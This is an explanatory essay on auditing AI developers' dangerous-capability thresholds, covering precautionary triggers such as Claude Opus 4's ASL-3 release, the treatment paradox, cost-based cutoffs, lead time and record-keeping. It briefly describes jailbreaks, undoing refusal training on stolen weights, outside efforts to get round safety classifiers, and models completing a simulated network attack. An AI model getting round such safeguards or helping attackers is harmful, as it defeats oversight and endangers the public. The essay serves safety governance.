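# Auditing dangerous-capability thresholds when crossing them changes the outcome

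## Capability thresholds and why triggering one hides the evidence

A capability threshold, or tripwire, is a stated level of dangerous ability that obliges an AI developer to act once one of its models reaches it. One example is the ability to guide someone with little training toward a biological weapon, and another is the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. A trigger is the developer's decision that a model has reached the threshold, or that the developer can no longer rule this out. The developer then adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, limits on access, and protection against theft of the model, and sometimes delays the release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks that set such thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes these frameworks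 as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Auditing a capability threshold means asking whether the developer set it at the right level and reacted in time. One can check many warnings, such as storm forecasts, by waiting to see what happens. A developer that reacts to its own warning can't check it this way, because the reaction is meant to prevent the harm that would have proved the warning right. If a year passes without an attack, the safeguards may have stopped one, or there may have been none to stop. The auditor lacks the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the trigger or the safeguards.

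Much of the public evidence on these questions comes from Anthropic because it has published long risk reports. This does not indicate that its thresholds are better or worse than its competitors'.

### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer by Holden Karnofsky that the Carnegie Endowment published in 2024, describes the general form of an idea he had helped develop in 2023. A developer commits that if a model has capability X, it will delay deployment or even development until mitigations Y are in place. In Karnofsky's worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and to store the model's weights, the numbers that make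 up the trained system, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Both are hard to achieve. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules, and anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse.

Part of the scheme's appeal was political, because people can support it whether they expect dangerous capabilities soon or decades from now. Those who expect them soon also expect protections to follow soon, while the others expect to have to do little beyond testing. This agreement holds only if the threshold is in roughly the right place, and checking that requires a way to measure how close a model is to dangerous capabilities.

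In Karnofsky's ideal experiment, determined people without relevant expertise would try to make and release a weapon, some with the model and others with only search engines and textbooks. The difference in success rates would measure the model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other available resources. Nobody can run this experiment, so developers use safer and easier substitutes, from laboratory exercises with harmless materials down to written questions. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but passing shows much less, because answering questions about biology is much easier than talking an amateur through months of laboratory work. Developers can therefore leave a buffer and act when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. A framework with a buffer will sometimes be triggered by models that do not have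 the capability, so an auditor needs more evidence before calling such a trigger a mistake.

Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes criteria for choosing tripwires, noting that companies had published theirs with little explanation of how they chose them. Among other things, a tripwire capability should have a plausible path to harm and very high potential damage, meaning a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. In principle, the mitigations should also reduce expected damage by enough to outweigh their drawbacks, including delays to beneficial uses. The paper pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. If a model passes it, the developer has no practical way left to show that the model lacks the capability,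 and Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

### How the frameworks work in 2026

Anthropic published the earliest of the three frameworks in September 2023. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is more conditional. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of other companies and what it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to doing alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections could set the pace and leave the world less safe.

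Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher is the ability to stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to design a novel weapon of this kind. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, and the fourth covers the automation of research, for now AI research. Earlier editions attached a fixed list of controls, an "AI Safety Level", to each level of capability. Anthropic found these lists too rigid for future models and now asks instead for a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Judging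 such an argument takes more expertise and leaves more room for dispute than checking a list item by item.

A company can declare a threshold met because of models that don't exist yet. Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress. On November 10, 2026, it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that one day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the declaration was based on a forecast about later models, but for the same reason, no test of Mythos 5.2 could confirm or refute it.

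OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

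OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology requires a model to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. This compares people who have the model with people who do not. An auditor asking about a past trigger needs a different comparison, between the model behind safeguards and the same model without them. A developer could measure uplift perfectly and still not know whether anyone would have used the model to do harm.

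OpenAI had not classified any model as Critical before 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August of that year, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, stated after more testing that the model did meet that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explained that the company released GPT-6 Astra two days later with strengthened protections. By then, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

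Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, meaning levels at which a model may pose severe risks without mitigation. The 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework left the response to each level to be decided case by case. Karnofsky noted in the Carnegie Endowment primer that this differed from the other two developers. The company did promise to hold back deployment or development, or to add further protocols, if a model reached the test thresholds before mitigations were ready. The framework's distinctive feature is the alert threshold, a score on an early-warning test set below the critical level so that a model should cross the alert first. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, the company said that the Pro model had passed the alert threshold for one cyber capability without reaching the critical level. The gap is meant to provide lead time, the interval between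 a trigger and the moment when unprotected use would become dangerous. Whether an alert provides enough lead time depends on how fast the next models improve, which the developer has to guess when it sets the score.

### Two precautionary triggers in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections because of concerns about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2. In announcing the decision, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required the new protections. It later called the decision precautionary, explaining that the model's test results had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background who tried to develop such weapons.

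According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but began preparing the protections because it thought the next models might. Anthropic described activating ASL-3 for Opus 4 as proactive. But its own rules required the stronger standard for any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so if it really doubted that Opus 4 was, it had little choice.

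The new protections were narrow. Classifiers, which are separate models trained on synthetic examples, monitored what users typed and what Opus 4 answered, and intervened when the exchange fell into a small class of weapons-related material. They were meant to stop extended help with a whole project, not isolated facts that anyone can look up or jailbreaks that work only for particular questions. A bug bounty program paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and more than 100 security controls protected the weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the security team would have a chance to notice. Anthropic acknowledged that the protections required moderate extra computation and blocked some legitimate questions by mistake. It said it might remove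 or adjust them if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving ASL-3 protections for models with this kind of capability. The commitment concerns what later models can do and doesn't settle whether Opus 4 needed those protections in May 2025.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. It had already outlined stronger safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology. On July 17 it launched ChatGPT Agent, a version of its assistant that can browse the web and operate software for the user, and rated it High in biology. In the safety document for the launch, the company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it had chosen the rating as a precaution.

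In both cases the trigger reflected the evaluators' uncertainty about what the model could do. A model that could help a novice might have produced the same test results that spring as one that fell just short, and either would have set off the same response. More testing can sometimes resolve this uncertainty, as it did for Astra within a few weeks. But even if Anthropic had later established exactly what Opus 4 could do, the auditor would still not know how many people would have tried to misuse it, or how far they would have got.

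### False alarms, misses and the treatment paradox

A developer can make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. A false alarm occurs when the developer triggers a threshold although the risk without safeguards was too small to justify them. A miss occurs when the developer leaves a model without safeguards although its risk justified them. Neither definition depends on whether the model crossed the written threshold, because the company may have set it too low or too high.

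Cost belongs in the definition because safeguards can be expensive. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced around Astra adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers, and that the company also paused about two weeks of training. Under Karnofsky's test of expected damage, whether a trigger was a false alarm depends on the stakes. If safeguards cost $50 million and remove 90% of the risk of a $10 billion catastrophe, they save $900 million in expectation when the chance of catastrophe is 10%, far more than they cost. When the chance is 0.1%, they save only $9 million, and the trigger was a false alarm. If the catastrophe were ten times larger, the same safeguards would save $90 million and be worth buying even at 0.1%.

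When a trigger is correct and the safeguards work, the response prevents the harm, so the trigger looks like a false alarm. This is called the treatment paradox. Medical researchers have studied it closely, and Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described it in *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless…* (2019). Suppose a hospital uses software to flag patients who are likely to deteriorate. Nurses watch the flagged patients more closely, doctors treat them earlier, and fewer of them deteriorate. Anyone who then checks the predictions finds many flagged patients who did fine. When the software and the treatment are better, the software's accuracy appears to decline faster. Refitting the software to the new data, the obvious repair, can do damage because the new version may rate such patients as low-risk when only treatment keeps their risk low. Lenert and colleagues recommended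 building the treatment into the model, so that it estimates the outcome given both the patient and the care.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalized the general problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In ordinary machine learning, one picks the model parameters θ that give the smallest average error on data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model in use and write it D(θ). A model is "performatively stable" if no other model has a smaller error on the data that its use produces. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model when the error function is well behaved and the data shift only gradually as the model changes. But a stable model need not be the best one available, even though the data it produces give no evidence against it.

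A threshold makes the problem worse because the response switches on all at once. Suppose a model carries a 10% yearly chance of serious harm without safeguards and a 1% chance with them. Its developer applies safeguards whenever it estimates the risk at more than 2%, and it has enough data to measure the rate of harm accurately. Starting from an estimate of 10%, the developer applies the safeguards. It then observes a rate of 1%, lowers its estimate and removes them, and the risk returns to 10%. No estimate matches the rate that results from acting on it, because estimates above 2% lead to a rate of 1% and lower estimates lead to a rate of 10%. The solution, proposed by Lenert and colleagues, is to track the risk with the response separately from the risk without it. Anthropic's exit clause for Opus 4 was consistent with this, since it made removal of the safeguards depend on what further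 tests showed about the model's capability, and a year without serious harm would not have been enough.

### Ten quiet triggers

An AI developer has only a handful of triggers to study, compared with a hospital's thousands of flagged patients, and everyone hopes the number of catastrophes will stay at zero. A calculation with invented but not outlandish numbers shows how little one can learn from such a record.

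Suppose that a threshold is either needed or needless. Without safeguards, each trigger carries a 10% chance of serious harm if the threshold is needed and a 0.1% chance if it is needless. Safeguards remove 90% of either risk, leaving 1% or 0.01%. The probability that ten triggers pass without harm is then 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, if the threshold is needed, and 0.9999¹⁰, or 99.9%, if it is needless. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which measures how strongly ten harmless triggers favor "needless". After seeing them, an auditor who began undecided, at 50%, should put the chance that the threshold was needless at 52%.

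Without safeguards, the same ten quiet cases would have had a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%, if the threshold was needed, and 99.0% if it was not. The ratio is about 2.8, which moves the undecided auditor to 74% confidence that the threshold was not needed, still a modest shift. A developer that missed a needed threshold ten times in a row would have a better than one-in-three chance of a quiet record, so such a record does not clear a company that left its models unprotected.

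The better the safeguards, the less the silence means:

| Risk removed by safeguards | Chance of ten quiet triggers if needed | Chance if needless | Likelihood ratio for "needless" | Quiet triggers needed for a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 99.0% | 2.8 | about 30 |
| 50% | 59.9% | 99.5% | 1.7 | about 60 |
| 90% | 90.4% | 99.9% | 1.1 | about 300 |
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.99% | 1.01 | about 3,000 |

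A single catastrophe would be far more informative, because it is 100 times as likely under a needed threshold as under a needless one, with or without safeguards. But nobody wants to learn from a catastrophe, and with 90% effective safeguards, ten needed triggers would have less than a one-in-ten chance of producing even one.

These figures also overstate what the record shows. They assume that the triggers are independent, although one developer may protect several models with the same filters, which would then fail together. They also assume that someone would promptly notice any harm and trace it to the right model. An attacker who got help from a chatbot may take a year to act on it, or may never mention the chatbot.

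The most serious problem with the table is that it assumes the effectiveness of the safeguards is known. If *p* is the risk per trigger without safeguards and *s* is the share of that risk the safeguards remove, then the record with safeguards on depends only on the product *p*(1 − *s*). A model with a 10% risk and safeguards that remove 90% of it leaves a 1% risk per trigger, and so does a model with a 1% risk and safeguards that do nothing. No statistical method can distinguish these two cases using outcomes alone, however many triggers are recorded. To separate them, an auditor has to measure *p* with the safeguards off, measure *s* directly, or find cases in which the safeguards differed.

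## Deciding what counts as a well-set threshold

Before looking at what happened, an auditor should define a well-set threshold in writing by deciding how much risk justifies a response. Someone who looks at the outcomes first can defend almost any verdict. If a year passed without incident, the developer can credit its safeguards, a critic can say the threshold was unnecessary, and each can find a standard that supports their view.

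Developers face the same temptation when test results arrive. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable, and that setting a limit in advance makes this harder. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends that experts agree on the threshold for an individual test while designing it, because disputes at that stage do much less damage than disputes over finished results. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company that can no longer move the limit has more reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. The auditor should therefore also settle in advance how to estimate it.

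Published thresholds rarely come with a criterion that an auditor could use to judge them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that Anthropic had not explained how it arrived at its thresholds and had described itself as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI defined severe harm but did not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed that developers should justify their thresholds (1.42 on average) but reached no consensus on how.

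A threshold can fail in four ways, and each needs a different fix. The developer may have measured the wrong ability, set the level too high or too low, left too little lead time, or tied the threshold to a response that doesn't fit the danger. Suppose a developer picks the right ability and the right level but needs six months to build filters against a danger three months away. Preparing faster or lowering the threshold would solve this equally well, but an auditor who reported only that the threshold was "badly set" would hide the fact that there are two options.

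### Measuring the right ability

Developers concerned about the same harm can set thresholds that measure different things. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's High level depends on what the model can do, such as automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording depended on the result: enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. A model could meet OpenAI's definition but not Google DeepMind's if, for instance, few attackers could use it. An auditor can check OpenAI's threshold largely by testing the model, but checking Google DeepMind's also requires estimating who would attack and how often.

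The wording may also leave unclear whose ability counts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes industry thresholds for not stating whether the model must be dangerous when used by a novice or by an expert. It also objects to comparing new models with AI systems already on the market. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, considers, among other factors, whether other public models have similar capabilities and few protections, in which case the company expects its own release to add little risk. This comparison is a reasonable way to estimate the risk added by one release, but if every developer compares its model with its rivals' latest releases, many small increases can add up to a large risk for which no developer was held responsible. A fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biology threshold, avoids this problem.

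A well-worded threshold also needs a test that shows whether a model has crossed it. Anterola and colleagues look for tests that current models have not mastered, that other teams have replicated, and that relate directly to the harm. They rejected one popular cyber benchmark because the best models already scored about 93%, and chose a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model had completed all the steps before 2026, but two models released in April 2026 have since done so. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation.

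One proposal is that a developer strengthen its safeguards once the lower confidence bound on a model's completion rate exceeds zero, with the number of trials and the computing budget fixed beforehand. Both need to be fixed because two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved results by up to 59%. The confidence bound adds less than it seems to, because under the proposal's method it exceeds zero as soon as the model succeeds once. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one success", and the chance of triggering it depends heavily on the number of trials. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in 10 trials and a 99% chance in 100.

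### The level: a cost rule from conflict prevention

Setting a threshold means deciding how high the risk should be before a developer responds. Economists who study war have worked on a closely related problem. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) used more than four million newspaper articles and the history of past violence to forecast, month by month, whether armed conflict would break out in more than 190 countries. They then asked how high the forecast risk should be before a policymaker intervenes, given that interventions often fail and cost money whether or not a conflict was coming.

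Let *r* be the risk of the harm if nobody responds, *I* the cost of responding, *e* the chance that the response works, and *L* the loss that a successful response averts. Doing nothing has an expected loss of *rL*. Responding costs *I* for certain and leaves an expected loss of *r*(1 − *e*)*L*, because the response fails with probability 1 − *e*. Responding is cheaper when

*I* + *r*(1 − *e*)*L* < *rL*, which simplifies to *r* > *I* / (*e* × *L*).

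Mueller and Rauh state the condition for intervening when a conflict is certain to break out, which is *I* < *e* × *L* in this notation. If the conflict has only a probability *r* of breaking out, the condition becomes *I* < *r* × *e* × *L*, so the cutoff for *r* is *I* / (*e* × *L*). Mueller and Rauh assume that a conflict costs $100 billion and an intervention $1 billion. If one intervention in four works, the cutoff is 1 / (0.25 × 100), or 0.04. If one in twenty works, it is 1 / (0.05 × 100), or 0.2.

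The paper's own optimal cutoffs are 0.047 and close to 0.2. Mueller and Rauh found them by testing different cutoffs on their forecasts for 2005 to 2020 and choosing those with the lowest total cost, rather than by using the formula. The two methods would agree exactly if every forecast were accurate, so that a forecast of 4% meant conflict in 4% of such cases. An optimum of 0.047 implies that when the forecast was between 4% and 4.7%, conflict broke out in fewer than 4% of cases, so intervening cost slightly more than it saved. The difference is small, but it shows that an auditor has to check how well the developer's risk estimates match reality before applying a cutoff to them.

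With interventions that work a quarter of the time, the rule recommends about 25 a month, and a conflict would have followed in 16% of those cases. The paper counts the other 84% as false positives because no outbreak was coming. But each $1 billion spent averts an average of $4 billion in losses (0.16 × 0.25 × $100 billion), so most of these interventions would not be false alarms by a standard that weighs risk against cost. In Lesotho, the forecast risk rose above the cutoff in August 2014, during a political crisis that included gunfire and an apparent coup attempt. The conflict database recorded no outbreak, so the paper counts this as a false positive too. An auditor using the cost rule would ask how high the risk was at the time, which can't be determined from the lack of an outbreak alone.

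The AI safeguards in the earlier example cost $50 million and remove 90% of the risk of a $10 billion catastrophe, so the cutoff is about 0.56%. A trigger at a risk of 2% would be justified even though 49 out of 50 such cases would end without a catastrophe if no safeguards were used.

Mueller and Rauh warn in their conclusion that the rule treats the risk as independent of the forecast and of the prospect of intervention. Public forecasts may change what governments and rebels believe, and so change the risk. They compare this to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that patterns observed under one policy can break down under another. Publishing a forecast could make it wrong or self-fulfilling. Similarly, announcing that a model has reached a dangerous level could attract people who want to misuse it, or drive away those who expect monitoring. The auditor therefore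 has to specify whether *r* leaves out only the safeguards or the announcement as well.

The paper also notes that nobody has measured prevention efforts outside countries with a history of conflict. A country where quiet diplomacy averted a war therefore appears in the data as peaceful, so the forecasts may be subject to the treatment paradox.

### Weak safeguards and irreversible harm

Since *e* is in the denominator, less effective responses raise the cutoff. A response that seldom works is therefore worth its cost only where the danger is greatest. When Mueller and Rauh cut the success rate from 25% to 5%, the best number of interventions fell from about 25 a month to about 10, and total savings fell from $13 trillion to $1 trillion.

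Applying this directly to AI would reward developers for having poor safeguards, because a developer with worse filters could wait longer before using them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that developers should leave a margin of safety because virtually all safeguards are unreliable. For models whose weights anyone can download, it suggests setting the threshold as low as halfway to the ability of human experts.

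The conflict comes from the number of available responses. Mueller and Rauh consider one kind of intervention, while a developer can add filters or withhold the model altogether. Suppose that filters cost 1 unit, withholding the model costs 5 units in lost benefits and always works, and the catastrophe costs 100. The cheapest choice then depends on the risk and on how well the filters work:

| Chance that the filters work | Add filters above a risk of | Withhold the model above a risk of |
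|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 40% |
| 25% | 4% | 5.3% |
| 5% | never worthwhile | 5% |

As the filters get worse, the risk at which the developer should first act rises, as in Mueller and Rauh's model, but only from 1.1% to 5%, while the risk at which it should withhold the model falls from 40% to 5%. Weak filters are therefore a reason to withhold a model at a lower risk. A developer that cites them to justify a high threshold has left withholding, its strongest response, out of the calculation.

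If irreversibility makes the loss ten times as large, every cutoff in the table falls to a tenth of its value, but weaker filters still raise the first cutoff and lower the second. Some regulators tighten limits more than proportionally. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for more consequential and less reversible harm, and cite a Dutch nuclear rule that limits the yearly probability of an accident killing 10 × *N* people to 10⁻⁵/*N*², so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. An auditor who adopts such a rule should state that it reflects a special aversion to large accidents, because that aversion does not follow from minimizing expected losses.

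Mueller and Rauh's model is also static. The policymaker decides only once, although in reality there would be later chances to act, such as through diplomacy after a missed outbreak of violence. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so waiting for more evidence before release is valuable. Suppose that a month of extra testing costs 0.4 units and catches a dangerous model four times in five without ever flagging a harmless one. With the other numbers unchanged, testing before an irrevocable release is worthwhile at any risk above about 0.5%, a tenth of the level that would justify withholding the model outright.

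Auditors therefore have to measure the safeguards as well as the model to judge whether a trigger calls for a fitting response. Anterola and colleagues estimated that safeguards would have to cut dangerous exposure to about 1.5% of the level under unrestricted public access to keep the additional yearly harm from a model with cyberattack abilities below $1 billion. This estimate uses their central assumptions, and they chose many of the inputs themselves. They offer the figure as a target for audits and do not claim that any existing safeguards achieve it. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that it remains unclear which protections are adequate for which level of ability (1.13).

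### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

The cutoff *I*/(*e* × *L*) is a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries routinely use such limits. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, because they can test what a model does more reliably than they can estimate how many people it will harm.

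Capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society has prepared. The same capability threshold can therefore correspond to quite different risks in different places. Koessler and colleagues suggest combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. The developer, or ideally a regulator, first decides how much risk is acceptable. The developer then traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm and sets the capability threshold at the point where the estimated risk would exceed that limit. For day-to-day decisions, the developer relies mainly on the capability threshold.

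Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm AI adds through misuse by multiplying the yearly number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success, then subtracting the harm that would occur without AI. An auditor can use the same breakdown to locate a mistake. If a developer predicted the success rate correctly but overestimated the number of attempts, the test was sound and the threshold was too low.

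The right capability level for a threshold also changes over time. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects thresholds to change as the surrounding infrastructure adapts to more capable AI. For instance, better screening of orders for dangerous biological materials would lower the risk from a model even if its abilities stayed the same. Auditors should judge a threshold by the conditions on the date it was triggered.

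In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents outside the private sector mildly favored basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.70), while private-sector respondents were neutral (−0.08). The survey does not show why. Companies may doubt the risk estimates or prefer not to publish the level of risk they accept.

### Lead time and the safety buffer

A developer that puts its trigger exactly at the dangerous level will probably be late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model testing as a search for the most severe danger that a system can demonstrate. They assume that a system never passes a test beyond its real ability, so the tests can underestimate it but never overestimate it. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity *k*, the chance that they have revealed the crossing of a dangerous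 level *y*\* by the time the true level is *y* is

1 − exp(−*k*(*y* − *y*\*)).

The chance of a warning is zero at the moment of crossing, when *y* equals *y*\*. With *k* = 1, it reaches 50% when the system is 0.7 units past the dangerous level and 90% at 2.3 units. The basic case for a safety buffer is that the developer would need to place the alert 2.3 units below the dangerous level to have a 90% chance of a warning before the system reaches it.

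Tests that use easy substitutes for dangerous tasks, such as written questions about biology, may overestimate a model's capabilities. A developer that relies on them already has some buffer, and an auditor should count it before asking for more.

A buffer measured in test scores must also leave enough time to respond. Engineers at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, have a similar problem with interlocks, automatic systems that intervene before a fault can damage the machine. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains that the distance between the interlock's threshold and the damage limit overstates the real margin, because the hazard keeps growing while the system detects it, processes the signal and acts. More precise instruments do not necessarily widen the margin, and a margin established for one beam energy may not hold at another.

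Suppose an AI developer sets its alert six months of progress below the dangerous level. If it tests every two months and takes a month to decide, the trigger may come three months after the model passes the alert, which leaves three months of lead time. Safeguards that take two months to install will be ready. If progress doubles in speed, the model crosses the same gap in three months and the lead time falls to zero. The safeguards then arrive two months late, even though the threshold and the tests haven't changed.

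Google sets its alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. If faster progress makes this buffer inadequate, Google plans to test more often or adjust the alerts. Since April 2026 it has also tracked lower capability levels for some risks, with proportionate protections. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google may respond by updating the threshold, provided it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This will sometimes be sensible, since the first threshold may have been too cautious. But a company that wanted to avoid acting would make the same change, so an auditor should look for evidence, dated before the change, that the critical level was distant.

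### Are the numbers good enough?

One objection is that nobody knows *r*, *e* or *L* for a catastrophe that has never happened. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that past incidents supply little data, and that knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which know more about attackers and weak points. They also acknowledge that a company can exploit the uncertainty to produce a convenient estimate that looks scientific. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. Their lowest cyber threshold depends only on the first complete attacks in the simulated network, not on estimates of harm.

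Koessler and colleagues argue that risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. Collman, Rogero and Brewer go further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, arguing that sound engineering requires a number even when it is a guess, and that developers who refuse to give one are still assuming the remaining risk is acceptable. Their argument is persuasive, at least for disclosure, because critics can correct a published guess. Grading warnings in words, as analysts of conflict warning do, avoids false precision but can hide how much risk the grader accepts.

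Applying the formula to a single best guess can lead an auditor to the wrong decision. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the average is about 5%, which exceeds a cutoff of 4%. An auditor who took 1% as a compromise between the two would wrongly decide against responding.

The costs need the same treatment. Suppose the auditor can say only that the response costs between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, works between 25% and 90% of the time, and averts a loss of $50 billion to $1 trillion. The cutoff then lies somewhere between 0.06% and 16%. Under all of these assumptions, a trigger at a risk of 20% was justified and one at 0.01% was a false alarm. For risks between the two ends of the cutoff range, the answer depends on which assumptions are right. Better estimates of the loss would narrow the range most, because the loss is uncertain by a factor of 20, compared with about 4 for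 each of the other two inputs. The auditor should write down the whole range before comparing it with the evidence, because anyone who picks a cutoff from it afterwards can justify almost any trigger.

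## Securing the record and the right to see it

An auditor who arrives a year after a trigger depends on what the developer wrote down at the time. A developer that assembles the record later already knows how things turned out and will be tempted to keep whatever fits the outcome. The same record is needed when a developer decides that a model has not crossed a threshold, because if that decision is wrong, there is no trigger for anyone to investigate.

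### What should be on file

The file should contain the exact wording of the threshold on the day of the decision, along with the safeguards it called for. Anthropic (2026) lists past versions of its policy with their effective dates and, for about half of them, a marked-up copy of the changes, so its wording is fairly easy to reconstruct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Opus 4 came out under ASL-3. It narrowed the security standard so that ASL-3 no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. An auditor would need both the March and May versions, because someone using only the March text would fault the company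 for lacking a protection it no longer promised, and someone using only the May text wouldn't know that the requirement had just changed.

The record should include the conditions that produced each test score. The most important condition is elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. In 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. Without these details, someone reading a low score a year later could take it as proof that the model was weak, when the testers may not have tried very hard.

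Developers also change how they score tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, reports that the company added two measures to a biological design task because they separated recent models better. The new measures changed the models' ranking, but Anthropic kept applying its pass marks to the old ones, so readers can still compare Opus 4.8 with its predecessors. The file should also record which tests the developer skipped, and why. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated tests of chemical and biological risk, with no human trials, reasoning that it had already judged a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be below the higher weapons threshold.

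Evidence can also become scarcer once safeguards are in place. Anthropic says in the same system card that it may analyze a model's crossing of a threshold in less detail when protections keep the risk low, because less depends on the answer. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but an auditor who later asks whether the safeguards were needed will find the least evidence about the models that had them.

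Dissent shows what people could have known. If an evaluator warned in May that a test was too easy, the company can't claim in December that nobody could have foreseen the problem. If nobody objected, a critic who calls the danger obvious has to explain why no one raised it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company collects internal feedback on each risk report and passes it to the chief executive and then to the board, but doesn't have to publish it. The most useful form of dissent is a numerical estimate that each evaluator writes down before talking to colleagues, because a consensus statement hides how much they disagreed.

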